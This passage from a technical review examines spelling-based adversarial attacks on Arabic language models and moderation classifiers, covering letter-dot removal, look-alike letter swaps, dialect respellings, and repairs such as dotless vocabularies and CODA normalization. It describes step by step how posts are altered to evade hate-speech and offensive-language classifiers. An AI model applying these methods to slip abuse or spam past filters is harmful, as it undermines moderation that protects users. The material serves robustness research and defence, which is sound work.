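| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 17% | 78 | 82% | 38% | 80 |
| mBERT | 87% | 48% | 39 | 45% | 18% | 42 |
| XLM-T | 94% | 73% | 21 | 22% | 43% | 29 |
| MARBERT | 99% | 86% | 13 | 13% | 45% | 5 |

AraBERT got every attacked tweet wrong, which again reflects tweets tailored to the model.

The models rank in the same order under both attacks. However, MARBERT lost more to swapped letters than to diacritics, while the other four models lost about the same or less. This fits MARBERT's tokenizer settings, which delete diacritics but do not correct wrong letters. The eight-point difference could also be due to chance if the team used only about 115 tweets.

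MARBERT still did far better than AraBERT, and the accent setting can't explain the difference here. Alajmi and colleagues attribute it to MARBERT's training on varied, noisy tweets. Its developers kept any tweet with at least three Arabic words, even if the rest was in another script. XLM-T, the other model trained on tweets, came second, which supports this explanation. Mixed scripts probably matter less than ordinary misspellings, which are also common in tweets, but no experiment has separated their effects.

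The perturbation rates are high enough to make readability doubtful. For example, swapping every dotted letter of هذا كتاب جميل gives هدا كثات حمتل. That changes five of 13 characters, or 38%, and a reader has to disregard nearly every dot to recover the sentence. The tweets for MARBERT had a rate of 45%. Either the attack changed almost every letter that has a look-alike, or the calculation counted each replacement as two edits, as the team's comments suggest. In the first case, many people would struggle to read the tweets too, and AraBERT's 0% would be weak evidence about attacks that readers can follow. Alshemali and Kalita's single-letter edits are better evidence of a practical weakness, though they were tested on older models.

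### Dot attacks on language models

*Evading Detection or Triggering False Alarms?* (Hawaii International Conference on System Sciences, 2026) describes an attack that automatically changes the placement of letter dots. The researchers tested it on deep-learning sentiment classifiers and on openly available large language models, such as Mistral, that they used to detect bots and moderate content. Accuracy fell significantly on Telegram messages and standard Arabic datasets, even when the attack changed very little of the text.

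A bot operator could use such edits to disguise automated messages as human ones. Someone could also alter a message so that the detector mistakes a person for a bot, which could be enough to get that person's account suspended.

In *GraphRAG-Based NLP at Risk*, Melhem, AlEroud and Albert (2025) used a dot-level attack against sentiment classifiers and against language models that retrieve information before they answer. With retrieval, a respelling can cause an error even if the model can read the altered word, because the search step may fail to match the word and the model may then never receive the relevant document.

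### Posts without dots in May 2021

Removing dots became a popular way to evade moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. Many Egyptian and other Arab users complained that Facebook and Twitter had removed posts expressing solidarity with Palestinians, according to Al-Monitor's *How Egyptians are using an ancient Arabic script to evade censors*. Some reported bans of 24 or 48 hours, and others lost their accounts. Fady Ramzy, a lecturer in digital media in Cairo, told the outlet that the platforms' algorithms were flagging certain words and hashtags. Users also put spaces, foreign symbols or extra letters between the letters of a word.

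Hyperallergic's *People Are Using an Ancient Method of Writing Arabic* describes a related case in which Instagram's moderation system treated the name of the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem as that of a terrorist organization. Facebook, Instagram's parent company, called the resulting removals "enforcement errors".

The activist Muhammad Hamameh explained the dotless method in an article, itself written without dots, for the Egyptian news site Mada Masr. Hamameh had also considered Morse code and replacing some letters with symbols. "We draw our letters, so we can simply ignore adding the points," Hamameh wrote, whereas a machine has a separate code for each letter. Websites converted text automatically, so users didn't need a special keyboard.

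These reports don't show how well the method worked. A dotless post may stay online because the filter failed to read it or because it would have stayed online anyway. To measure the effect, someone would have to submit the same messages with and without dots.

The users couldn't see any scores and removed all the dots instead of searching for the most damaging edit. A fair test of this method therefore applies one fixed conversion to every text.

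### What dotless text did to CAMeLBERT

In 2021, Rom and Bar fine-tuned CAMeLBERT-Mix on ordinary text for two tasks, then removed the dots from the test texts with a fixed conversion table.

One task was to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The other was named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organizations in a text. Rom and Bar scored both with F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's positive findings that are correct) and recall (the share of the true cases that it finds):

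F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Removing the dots lowered the sentiment score, the average F1 of the positive and negative labels, from 70.55 to 44.86. The score for names fell from 81.39 to 9.16.

Unknown tokens caused most of the damage. The sentiment score probably held up better because one intact word can reveal the opinion of a whole tweet. For example, neither رائع ("wonderful") nor ممل ("boring") has letter dots, so the conversion leaves them unchanged. Recognizing names requires a decision about each word, and for an unknown token the model has only the surrounding words to use, which may also be unknown.

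### Three repairs

Rom and Bar then tried three ways to make the same model handle dotless text without training it again.

The simplest method is to remove the dots from the tokenizer's vocabulary. The entry كتاب becomes كٮاٮ but keeps its identification number, so the network still receives the vector it learned for "book". But different entries can become identical. This happened to 5,852 of the 30,000 entries (19.5%) and left some identification numbers unused. If the vocabulary contains both نجار ("carpenter") and بحار ("seas"), the two merge into one entry and one word gets the other's vector.

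Another option is to add dotless spellings to the tokenizer's vocabulary, each with the same token ID as the dotted original, so that the tokenizer accepts both dotted and dotless text. Rom and Bar added 17,280 of these, which gave about 57% of the token IDs two spellings. They skipped dotless spellings that were already in the vocabulary, so some words can still be confused. For example, جار ("neighbour") becomes حار ("hot") without its dot, so if the vocabulary already contains حار, a dotless "neighbour" still gets the vector for "hot".

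The remaining repair restores the dots before the text reaches the classifier, so the classifier and its tokenizer can stay unchanged. Rom and Bar built a tool for this, AReDotter, by further training an Arabic-to-English translation model to convert dotless Arabic into ordinary Arabic. For training data, they paired each of 10 million tweets with an automatically generated dotless copy.

| Test text and repair | Sentiment F1 | Share of loss recovered | Names F1 | Share of loss recovered |
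|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 70.55 | – | 81.39 | – |
| Dotless, no repair | 44.86 | – | 9.16 | – |
| Dotless, undotted vocabulary | 64.50 | 76% | 72.85 | 88% |
| Dotless, extended vocabulary | 65.03 | 79% | 71.68 | 87% |
| Dotless, AReDotter | 68.27 | 91% | 67.97 | 81% |

Restoring the dots worked best for sentiment, and changing the vocabulary worked best for names. Rom and Bar attribute this to the translation model that restores the dots, which generates a new sentence word by word and can produce words unrelated to the input. A stray word rarely changes the overall opinion in a tweet, but it can replace a name or shift its position. The difference between the two vocabularies was too small to matter.

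The results cover text with every dot removed using the same table as the repairs. A user could instead remove only some dots, producing a word like كٮاب, which matches neither the ordinary nor the dotless entry in an extended vocabulary. An undotted vocabulary can handle this word if the software first removes the remaining dots from the input. The same step would protect against most dot swaps, because كباب and كتاب both become كٮاٮ. The software would also have to standardize the bare shapes, since one website may write a dotless ب as ٮ and another as ى, which looks the same in the middle of a word.

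This makes the undotted vocabulary the most broadly useful of the three repairs, even though it has neither of the best sentiment scores. Its drawback is that it also removes the dots from ordinary posts. Rom and Bar tested the repairs only on dotless text, but an ordinary sentence without its dots is the same input, so the sentiment score on ordinary posts would fall from 70.55 to 64.50. An extended vocabulary would leave ordinary posts almost unaffected. A system could switch to the undotted vocabulary only when it detects characters such as ٮ, but it would then lose the protection against swaps, which use everyday letters.

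### Why lost dots are hard to restore

In Rom and Bar's example, نجار ("carpenter") and بحار ("seas") both become ٮحار without dots. So do تجار ("merchants") and بخار ("steam"). The first letter of ٮحار could be any of five letters, the second any of three and the last either of two, so there are 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 possible spellings. Most of them aren't words, but a program still has to choose among those that are.

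If *U* is the function that removes dots, the best guess for a dotless word *u* is the word *w* that is most probable in its context, among all words with that bare shape:

*ŵ* = the *w* with *U*(*w*) = *u* that maximizes *P*(*w* | context)

In a text about furniture, ٮحار is likely to mean "carpenter", and in one about shipping, "seas". In a short post that says only that someone met some ٮحار, "merchants" is plausible but not certain. If the most likely word has a 70% probability given the context, even a perfect program will choose the wrong word 30% of the time.

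Al-Shaibani and Ahmad measured the entropy of several text collections with and without dots. Entropy is the average information per word, in bits, calculated from how often each word occurs. Because a word's dotted form completely determines its dotless form, the difference between the two figures is exactly the uncertainty that remains about a word when someone knows its bare shape and nothing about its context:

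*H*(*W* | *U*(*W*)) = *H*(*W*) − *H*(*U*(*W*))

| Text | Entropy with dots | Entropy without dots | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quran | 11.02 | 10.87 | 0.15 bits |
| News | 13.10 | 12.87 | 0.23 bits |
| Sayings of the Prophet | 10.92 | 10.67 | 0.25 bits |
| Wikipedia | 13.20 | 12.94 | 0.26 bits |
| Classical poetry | 14.33 | 13.70 | 0.63 bits |

An uncertainty of 0.26 bits is equivalent to that of a choice between two words when one has a probability of about 96%. It is this low because many bare shapes fit only one common word. The uncertainty is more than twice as high for poetry, which has a large vocabulary. None of the collections consists of social-media posts, for which the uncertainty may be higher because dialect spelling varies more.

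The averages explain why native speakers can read dotless posts and why programs restore most words correctly. Al-Shaibani and Ahmad trained a network on about 1.4 million Arabic Wikipedia samples. It labels each bare shape with a dotted letter, so unlike a translation model, it can't insert or drop words. Rom and Bar had suggested this kind of design as the next step. The network got 4.7% of words and 1.13% of characters wrong. Most errors were in rare words, especially names, and in words with several possible readings.

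A newer network in *Character Iconicity vs. Arbitrariness* (Alomari, Ahmad and Al-shaibani, 2026) did about as well, with errors in 5.1% of words and 1.25% of characters. Progress on this task therefore seems slow, although the two teams prepared their texts somewhat differently.

With an error rate of 4.7%, a 15-word post would come out fully correct only 49% of the time if the errors were independent. The errors are also likely to fall on words that matter for moderation, because names of people and groups are often rare and the program has no context for resolving a deliberately ambiguous word.

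### Models trained on dotless text

A developer can avoid restoring the dots by removing them from both the training texts and the input. Al-Shaibani and Ahmad tested this on seven tasks. For each task, they trained one network on dotted text and one on dotless text, using the settings that worked best for the dotted version. The table shows some of their results. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches a human one.

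| Task | Units | Measure | Dotted | Dotless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of book reviews | Words | Accuracy | 74.70 | 75.56 |
| Sentiment of book reviews | Groups of joined letters | Accuracy | 78.04 | 77.34 |
| News topics | Words | Accuracy | 97.81 | 96.83 |
| Metre of classical poems | Characters | Accuracy | 95.01 | 94.29 |
| Parts of speech | Words | Accuracy | 94.40 | 93.39 |
| Names | Words | F1 | 54.77 | 55.34 |
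| Arabic-to-English translation | Words | BLEU | 25.85 | 27.10 |
| Arabic-to-English translation | Subword pieces | BLEU | 31.48 | 29.77 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. With 2,338 test reviews, each sentiment score has a margin of error of nearly two points, so neither spelling is clearly better for that task. Removing the dots shrank the whole-word vocabulary by about a third, from 25,908 entries to 17,576.

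CAMeLBERT, trained on dotted text, lost 26 points on sentiment and 72 on names when tested on dotless text. The comparison with Al-Shaibani and Ahmad's networks suggests that most of that loss came from the mismatch between training and test text, and little from the missing information. But those networks were small and had no pre-training. Their score for names was far below CAMeLBERT's 81.39, and a model that makes better use of the dots might lose more without them.

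Training on dotless text also gives exact protection against many swaps. Let *x′* be a text in which an attacker has swapped letters that share a shape in that position. Removing the dots from the original and the altered text gives the same result:

*U*(*x′*) = *U*(*x*)

A classifier trained on dotless text therefore gives both the same label. Its accuracy stays at its normal level, for example 75.56% on the book reviews, however many dots the attacker moves or removes. Unlike deleting diacritics, this defence doesn't restore the original text, so the classifier loses the distinction between "carpenter" and "seas" in every post.

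The protection doesn't cover all of Alshemali and Kalita's 13 groups. To undo swaps between ه and ة, or between ي, ى and ئ, the software must also merge letter-form variants. Replacing ك with ل, or a final ب with ن, changes the basic shape, so the protection doesn't undo it, though readers can see the change from ب to ن more easily.

To test whether these good results depend on the traditional letter shapes, Alomari and colleagues generated 2,000 random ways to merge the letters into 19 groups, the same number as in dotless text, and tried four of them. On the book reviews, with whole words as units, the random groupings scored between 74.6% and 76.8%, compared with 76.0% for the real shapes and 75.9% for dotted text. On news topics, all versions scored between 97.1% and 98.0%. Scores varied more on the poems, where dotted text reached 96.0%, the real shapes 94.6%, and the random groupings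 between 92.7% and 95.5%.

To a classifier, replacing ت with ب is as large a change as replacing it with م. Only human readers benefit from the similar shape of ت and ب. Grouping letters at random reduces the vocabulary as much as grouping them by shape, but it doesn't systematically protect against dot attacks, because it usually separates the letters an attacker would swap.

Alomari (2025), in *Efficient Text Representation for Arabic Nlp*, went further and merged letters until as few as seven distinct characters remained. The models still performed strongly on every task. This may reflect the tasks as much as the script. A news article contains so many clues to its topic that a model can confuse many of its words and still classify it correctly. A moderation system may have to judge a five-word post in which one word decides the label, and none of these experiments tested that.

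### Large language models and missing dots

A byte-based tokenizer encodes the dotless letter ٮ as the two bytes D9 AE, so a large language model that uses one still receives the word, whereas CAMeLBERT loses it. The byte sequence is unfamiliar, but the model may be able to interpret it from context. How well current models do this when they classify fully dotless Arabic posts is an open question.

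The closest measurement comes from Judeo-Arabic, the Arabic that Jewish communities in the medieval Arab world wrote in Hebrew letters. The Hebrew alphabet has only 22 letters, so writers could put a dot above seven of them to represent additional Arabic sounds. For example, ד stands for د, and with a dot it stands for ذ. In some manuscripts, these dots are missing or misplaced.

In *A Tale of Two Scripts*, Moreno Gonzalez, Alhafni and Habash (2025) converted a philosophical work of about 40,000 words from Hebrew into Arabic script, once with dots and once without. They used a fixed table to replace each Hebrew letter with an Arabic one, which left many spelling mistakes, and then used GPT-4o to correct the text. In the dotless version, GPT-4o received ذلك ("that") as دلك, the same form a social-media user would produce by removing the dot.

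The corrected text scored 90.4% with the dots and 86.4% without them. On the words that needed a dot, the score fell from 93.4% to 72.1%. The overall loss was small because most words have none of the seven letters. Judging by the two drops, about a fifth of the text needed dots, if the other words were unaffected. On words that had lost the dots of several letters, GPT-4o scored 31.5%.

Newer models may restore more of these words, and the test had unusual features that could make it harder, such as its medieval vocabulary. But it was easier than a dotless post in another way, because Hebrew has separate letters for *b*, *t*, *n* and *y*, which all look the same at the start or in the middle of a dotless Arabic word. Removing the dots from Arabic also affects 15 letters instead of seven, so words with several missing dots, on which GPT-4o did worst, are far more common in dotless Arabic.

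## Dialect spellings and sound-based misspellings

Besides replacing letters with ones that look similar, a writer can replace them with ones that sound similar. Arabic speakers do this every day when they write in dialect, so readers are used to it. Software can't simply correct these spellings, because the dialects have no official spelling.

### One word, 27 spellings

No academy sets spelling rules for any dialect, and writers have no large body of edited dialect literature to copy. They spell a word either as they pronounce it or like the related MSA word. According to *A Large Scale Corpus of Gulf Arabic* (2016), even a single writer's spelling is often inconsistent. Shaban and Habash (2025), in *The Arabic Generality Score*, give the example of قلب (*qalb*, "heart"), which people in Beirut pronounce *'alb*, with a glottal stop. A writer there may type ألب, which follows the sound,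 or قلب, which follows the word's origin.

The choices multiply in longer words. Habash, Eryani and colleagues, in *Unified Guidelines and Resources for Arabic Dialect Orthography*, found 27 spellings of the Egyptian word *mabi'ulhāsh* ("he does not say it") on the web. Most of the variation comes from three parts of the word:

| Part of the word | Ways to write it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| *ma*, "not" | م attached, ما attached, or ما as a separate word | 3 |
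| The prefix for "he" | ي, or nothing | 2 |
| *'ul*, "say" | قول, قل, ئول, ؤل or ئل | 5 |

Together these choices allow 3 × 2 × 5 = 30 spellings, close to the 27 in actual use. A Google search in 2017 returned about 26,000 results for مبيقولهاش and 13,000 for ما بيقولهاش, but no more than about 100 for any spelling with a hamza. Egyptians who pronounce a glottal stop in this word nearly always write ق. A spelling that follows the sound can therefore be easy to read but rare in a model's training text.

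Pronoun endings and attached particles add more variants. In Doha, "your eyes", said to a woman, ends in a *ch* sound, which writers spell as عيونج, عيونش or عيونتس. In the Levant, the prefix *b-*, which marks an ongoing action, sounds like *m* before *n*, so "we write" can be spelled بنكتب or منكتب. The same pronunciation can also have different meanings in different places, as with *ktāba*, which means "his book" in Abu Dhabi and "her book" in Damascus.

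### Respelling a word or replacing it

A robustness test should distinguish three kinds of change:

- A dialect spelling writes the same word with its local sound, as when someone in Jeddah writes تامن for ثامن ("eighth").
- A spelling error breaks an MSA rule, as when someone writes هاذا for هذا ("this") because the word has a long *ā* that the standard spelling omits.
- A switch to a dialect word replaces the word itself, for example أريد ("I want") with بدي in Beirut or عايز in Cairo.

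Only dialect spellings and spelling errors, not dialect vocabulary, are spelling perturbations. A model that fails on the dialect word بدي may never have learned it, in which case correcting the spelling won't help. Shaban and Habash cite a finding that 37% to 67% of words differ between MSA and the dialects, so a test that translates whole sentences into dialect measures vocabulary more than spelling.

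A dialect respelling can accidentally produce another real word, as the swap between كرة and كره does. Cairo speakers pronounce ثورة ("revolution") with an *s*, and spelling it that way gives سورة, the MSA word for a chapter of the Quran.

### The phonetic attack on five classifiers

Alajmi and colleagues replaced characters in tweets to imitate the spelling of another dialect. For example, they changed الصديق هو من يواسيك وقت الضيق ("a friend is someone who comforts you in hard times") to ألصديق هوا من يواسيك وقت الضيق. The hamza added to the first word is a spelling error. The added alif in هوا writes out the last vowel of *huwwa* ("he"), as many dialect writers do, although هوا can also mean "air". The grammar and vocabulary remain MSA, so the changed sentence isn't in dialect.

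| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Points lost | Minimum success rate | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMeLBERT | 95% | 64% | 31 | 33% | 33% |
| mBERT | 87% | 65% | 22 | 25% | 17% |
| XLM-T | 94% | 80% | 14 | 15% | 36% |
| AraBERT | 94% | 91% | 3 | 3% | 28% |
| MARBERT | 99% | 97% | 2 | 2% | 37% |

The average loss is about 14 points, compared with 49 for visually similar letters and 50 for diacritics. The example has two edits in 29 characters, a perturbation rate of 7%. At the average rates in the table, a sentence of that length would have five to eleven edits, unless the team counted each replacement twice. The typical altered tweet was therefore probably harder to read than the example.

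AraBERT's results show that the kind of edit matters more than the number. The model lost 94 points when look-alike letters replaced 31% of the text, but only three points when the phonetic attack changed 28%. Perhaps the phonetic edits mostly affected pronouns and other words that express no opinion, as in the example, or produced misspellings that were already in AraBERT's training data.

### Why CAMeLBERT fell furthest

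Alajmi and colleagues call CAMeLBERT's result surprising because its training text included dialects. They suggest that the model generalizes poorly to unseen Arabic, but this does not explain why AraBERT, which was trained on Modern Standard Arabic, did so much better. The 27-point gap is too large to be chance, even if the team tested only about 115 tweets per model.

The treatment of hamza explains part of the ranking. MARBERT's tokenizer deletes hamza marks, so it turns ألصديق back into الصديق before the network receives it. But AraBERT and CAMeLBERT both keep hamzas, so this can't explain the difference between them.

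Vocabulary size may also matter. AraBERT's vocabulary is about twice as large as CAMeLBERT's, so it may have whole pieces for more of the common misspellings. XLM-T doesn't fit this pattern, because it has fewer Arabic pieces than either but lost less than half as much as CAMeLBERT.

Training on dialects may also help mainly with text written entirely in dialect, where the surrounding words help the model interpret a phonetic spelling. The attack in the example puts the spelling into an MSA sentence instead. The tweets MARBERT was trained on probably contained many such mixtures, which would be consistent with its small loss.

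The comparison is uneven because the team generated separate altered tweets for each model, and CAMeLBERT's had almost twice the perturbation rate of mBERT's. mBERT was more sensitive, losing 1.3 points of accuracy for each percentage point of perturbation, compared with 0.9 for CAMeLBERT. This may be because mBERT was trained on little Arabic text, all of it in MSA.

To find the cause, a tester could give all five models the same altered tweets and report the results for hamzas, added vowels and changed consonants separately. Until someone does, the figures don't show that dialect training makes a model weaker against dialect spellings.

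### Plain and emphatic consonants

Arabic has pairs of consonants that differ mainly in the position of the back of the tongue. The plain letters س, د and ت (*s*, *d* and *t*) have the emphatic partners ص, ض and ط, which sound heavier. Confusing them can turn one word into another, as Habash and colleagues show with تيار ("current") and طيار ("pilot"). In dialects, the pronunciation sometimes shifts. People in Amman say *fustān* ("dress") with an emphatic *t*, so some write فسطان instead of فستان.

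Laatyaoui and Saber used these pairs to attack a classifier of book reviews. Their attack works as follows:

1. Rank the words by the combined head and tail score.
2. If the top word contains one of the six letters, replace it with its partner. If it contains several, choose one of them at random.
3. If it contains none of them, add an alif to the end of the word.

Writers are often unsure when to write an alif, and the added alif imitates the resulting mistakes. Some written alifs are silent, as at the end of عملوا ("they worked"), and some long *ā* sounds are written without an alif, as in هذا ("this"). Stronger versions of the attack alter the top two or top five words.

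In one printed example, a reader calls a collection of articles among the finest they have read and thanks its author, Yasser Hareb. The attack misspells five words, including قرأت ("I read"), which becomes قرأط, شكرا ("thanks"), which becomes شكراا, and ياسر ("Yasser"), which becomes ياصر. The classifier's label changes from positive to negative, even though أجمل ("finest") is unchanged.

The following table includes the comparison attacks that Laatyaoui and Saber ran on the same classifier.

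| Attack | Accuracy | Points lost | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.08% | – | – |
| Sound-based, top word | 71.84% | 2.24 | 3.0% |
| Sound-based, top two words | 70.86% | 3.22 | 4.3% |
| Sound-based, top five words | 69.23% | 4.85 | 6.5% |
| Sound-based, one random word | 72.88% | 1.20 | 1.6% |
| Replaced letter only, top word | 72.97% | 1.11 | 1.5% |
| Added alif only, top word | 72.35% | 1.73 | 2.3% |
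| Two letters exchanged in a random word | 72.34% | 1.74 | 2.3% |
| Look-alike letter | 69.80% | 4.28 | 5.8% |

The 3.0% for the one-word attack matches its 696 successes, out of about 23,200 reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly.

Laatyaoui and Saber's figures suggest that replacing a letter works better than adding an alif in words that allow both, although they conclude that adding an alif works better. The full attack lowered the classifier's score by 2.24 points, of which replacements account for 1.11. The remaining 1.13 must come from alifs added to words without any of the six letters. Adding alifs to all top words lowered the score by 1.73 points, so alifs in words that do contain one of the letters account for only about 0.60. Replacing a letter in those same words did nearly twice as much damage. Adding an alif did more damage overall only because it can be added to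 any word.

Similar sound can help the reader, but it doesn't make an edit more harmful to the classifier. In randomly chosen words, sound-based edits lowered the classifier's score by 1.20 points, while exchanging two letters lowered it by 1.74. The sound-based attack did more damage than the letter exchange in the published comparison because it targeted important words and altered two of them.

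Under the one-word attack, precision on positive reviews fell from 75.89% to 72.86%, while recall fell only from 70.46% to 69.45%. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, this means that about three-quarters of the successful attacks made the classifier label a negative review as positive.

### An English model and 20 readers

Because the classifier was built on an English model, its low success rates aren't evidence that sound-based misspellings are harmless to Arabic models.

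The only result for an Arabic model is from the transfer test, in which a version of AraBERT also misclassified 31.47% of the successful examples. Laatyaoui and Saber don't report how many of the 696 original reviews AraBERT already mislabelled, and those errors could account for part of the 31.47%. An attack aimed directly at AraBERT might also find other weak points.

The 20 native readers noticed the sound-based edits less often than the look-alike letters (44% against 52%). The added alifs account for this difference, but readers noticed swaps between plain and emphatic letters more often than the look-alike letters. Overall, look-alike letters were the stronger choice for an attacker, with almost twice the success rate and perhaps only slightly more risk of detection.

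### A common spelling for dialects

The Conventional Orthography for Dialectal Arabic (CODA) is a set of spelling rules that researchers designed for language software. The first version, from 2012, covered Egyptian Arabic. Habash and colleagues later extended the rules to the dialects of 28 cities. The following example comes from Alhafni, Al-Towaity and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Dialect Identification in Automatic Dialectal Text Normalization*. A Beirut speaker orders two hamburgers and two coffees to go:

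| Original spelling | CODA | Meaning | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| إزا | اذا | "if" | ذ, which the speaker pronounces *z* |
| أهوة | قهوة | "coffee" | ق, which the speaker pronounces as a glottal stop |
| آخدون | آخذهن | "I take them" | ذ pronounced *d*, and a standard ending for "them" |
| بدي | بدي | "I want" | None, because it is a dialect word |

Under the guidelines, published online as *CODA*, a dialect word is spelled with the letters of the related MSA word if the difference in sound is on a list of common changes. For example, ق represents seven dialect pronunciations besides *q*. The feminine ending is always written ة, however people pronounce it. The guidelines also separate some particles that speakers run together, so "I did not tell her" in Cairo is written ما قلت لهاش.

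CODA keeps dialect words, word order and prefixes instead of translating them into MSA. For example, it keeps the Egyptian future prefix in حتقول ("you will say"), which would be ستقول in MSA. This offers a practical way to separate respelling from replacement, because two forms with the same CODA spelling, such as ألب and قلب, are normally spellings of one word. The forms بدي and عايز have different CODA spellings, so swapping one for the other is replacement.

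The CODA spelling isn't always the most common one. For "he does not say it", CODA requires ما بيقولهاش, which had half as many search results as مبيقولهاش. A model trained on raw tweets may therefore handle some nonstandard spellings better than the CODA forms.

### Converting posts automatically

Alhafni and colleagues trained models to convert ordinary dialect spelling to CODA. They used 10,000 sentences from Beirut, Cairo, Doha, Rabat and Tunis, including 7,000 for training and 1,500 for the final test. Their best system first identifies the dialect, then gives a text-generating model the sentence and a short phrase in that dialect, such as "in Beirut we say". The phrase matters because the same spelling may need different corrections in different cities.

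Alhafni and Habash (2025), in *Enhancing Text Editing for Grammatical Error Correction*, used a tagger that assigns each subword an instruction, such as "keep" or "replace the last letter with ة", instead of rewriting the sentence. On a set of MSA comments, it ran six times faster than a comparable text-generating model, which matters for a platform with millions of posts.

Both studies scored the systems' corrections with *F*₀.₅, a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall:

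*F*₀.₅ = 1.25 · precision · recall / (0.25 · precision + recall)

The test results, in per cent, were as follows:

| System | Precision | Recall | *F*₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-generating model with dialect phrase | 88.4 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Tagger | 89.4 | 76.6 | 86.5 |
| Three models voting | 92.2 | 77.7 | 88.9 |
| GPT-4o | 56.1 | 54.8 | 55.9 |

CODA includes many arbitrary decisions, so a readable spelling can still count as wrong. GPT-4o's low score therefore doesn't mean that it misunderstood the sentences. Newer models may do better.

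Even the best systems miss more than a fifth of the necessary corrections, and an attacker who can try several spellings needs only one that gets through. The systems can also damage ordinary posts. In a sample of 100 errors by a text-generating model, Alhafni and colleagues classed 28 as hallucinations, meaning outputs that were not plausible spellings of the intended word. The tagger may avoid some of these errors, but it is built on AraBERT and uses its tokenizer, so altered characters could cause errors in the tagger as well as the classifier.

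A perfect converter would undo both edits in Alajmi and colleagues' example, because CODA permits ا without a hamza at the start of a word and requires هو for "he". Nobody has tested this on the altered tweets. The training sentences are translations of travel phrases, which have little in common with insults or spam. Alhafni and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether conversion improves sentiment analysis or any other task.

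### What conversion removes

Converting text to CODA removes evidence of how the writer speaks. The spelling ألب suggests a writer from a place where ق is pronounced as a glottal stop, such as Beirut. The CODA form قلب fits Beirut's *'alb*, Doha's *galb* and MSA's *qalb* equally well. Researchers who need the pronunciation record it separately in a phonetic alphabet called CAPHI.

The designers have restored one such distinction. Early rules gave the Egyptian future prefix a single spelling, ح, although some speakers pronounce it *h* and write ه. The current guidelines allow both spellings because speakers care about the difference.

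A sentiment label should rarely depend on a regional accent, but a hate-speech label might, for instance if someone imitates a region's speech to mock its people. A program that identifies dialects would also lose useful clues without spellings that reflect accent, though it could still rely on words such as بدي and عايز.

*The Generator-Eraser Paradox* (2026), a set of guidelines for dialect resources, recommends storing the original spelling and applying CODA as a separate, documented step. Many spellings map to the same CODA form, so the original can't be recovered from that form alone. A moderation system that keeps both versions can classify both and send the post to a human reviewer if the labels differ.

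## Evading hate-speech, offensive-language and spam classifiers

Most of the attacks described so far targeted sentiment classifiers. Moderation classifiers determine whether a post stays online or a message reaches its recipient, so people have a practical reason to respell what they write. Some want to hide abuse or spam, and others want to keep lawful posts from being removed by mistake.

### Few words and two kinds of error

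An insult, unlike a long book review, may depend on a single word. *Adversarially Robust Multitask Learning for Offensive and Hate Speech Detection in Arabic* (Alshahrani and Aksoy, 2025) gives the example أنت انسان حاسد ("you are an envious person"). Replacing س with the similar-sounding ص changes the last word to حاصد ("reaper"), which leaves nothing negative in the sentence for a classifier to detect. Another of the paper's examples changes المفسدة ("corrupting") to المفيدة ("useful"), but this isn't a valid attack because readers would also take the new sentence as a compliment.

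The same word can be harmful in one post and harmless in another. *Arabic hate speech detection using deep learning*, a survey of research from 2020 to 2024, quotes a maxim that killing the flowers cannot prevent spring from arriving, which mentions killing without hostility. It also notes that ناصح means "overweight" in the Levant, "smart" in Egypt and "advisor" in the Gulf. A filter that searches for forbidden words would flag some of these innocent uses and still miss a respelled insult.

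In a sentiment test, any change from a right label to a wrong one counts as a success. Someone who evades moderation wants only one of the two possible errors, a harmful post that the classifier labels as harmless. The opposite error silences lawful speech. A test should therefore report both rates:

miss rate = harmful posts not flagged / all harmful posts

false-alarm rate = harmless posts flagged / all harmless posts

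Harmful posts are usually a small minority, so even a low false-alarm rate can mean that most flagged posts are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 posts are hateful, and that a classifier flags 90% of these and 2% of the rest. It then flags 900 hateful posts and 1,980 harmless ones, so 69% of the flagged posts are false alarms. If respelling raises the miss rate from 10% to 30%, another 200 hateful posts get through. If it raises the false-alarm rate from 2% to 3%, the classifier flags another 990 harmless posts.

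Accuracy is a poor measure for such data, since a program that flagged nothing would classify 99% of these posts correctly. Researchers often use macro-F1 instead, the plain average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless posts. That program would have an F1 of 0 for harmful posts and 99.5% for harmless ones, so its macro-F1 would be about 50%. However, macro-F1 doesn't show whether a classifier is missing more harmful posts or wrongly flagging more harmless ones.

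### An attack on a hate-speech classifier

Tests of Arabic moderation classifiers are recent. The workshop paper *Adversarial Robustness of Transformer-based Arabic Offensive Language Detectors* appeared in December 2023. Laatyaoui and Saber also mention a 2024 study in which word-level changes, chosen with a method for explaining predictions, fooled offensive-language classifiers built on the Arabic models AraBERT and QARiB.

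Alshahrani and Aksoy tested both offensive language and hate speech, which they treated as offensive language that targets people for characteristics such as religion, gender or ethnicity. They started from OSACT2020, a collection of Arabic tweets labelled separately for each category. Because it contained little hate speech, they added 1,442 hateful posts from two other collections to the training data. They also collected 4,136 offensive posts from X and labelled 3,787 of them as hate speech. They left the test set unchanged so that hateful posts would remain as rare as in the original collection.

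The posts were collected from X with keyword filters, which is an efficient way to find rare material. But a classifier trained on them may learn to rely on the same keywords that an evader would respell.

Their best classifier combines MARBERTv2, a successor to MARBERT with additional training on MSA, and a BiGRU, a network that processes the sequence of word vectors in both directions. It is a multitask model that learns both labels together, with most layers shared and a separate branch at the end for each label.

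To attack it, Alshahrani and Aksoy removed each word of a post in turn and measured how much the classifier's score dropped. They then altered the most influential word, or translated the whole post into English and back:

| Change | Original | Altered |
|---|---|---|
| Replace a letter with a look-alike, a neighbour on the keyboard or a digit | حيوان ("animal") | 7يوان |
| Insert spaces | وقح ("insolent") | و ق ح |
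| Delete a letter | تافهه ("worthless") | تاهه |
| Swap neighbouring letters | خائن ("traitor") | اخئن |
| Translate into English and back | Whole post | Whole post |

They used these five changes in rotation and made one altered copy of each post. A persistent evader could try all five on the same post, so the test probably understates what they could achieve.

The table gives the macro-F1 of the MARBERTv2 classifier at each stage, in per cent:

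| Training | Test posts | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task, original data | Unaltered | 85 | 93 |
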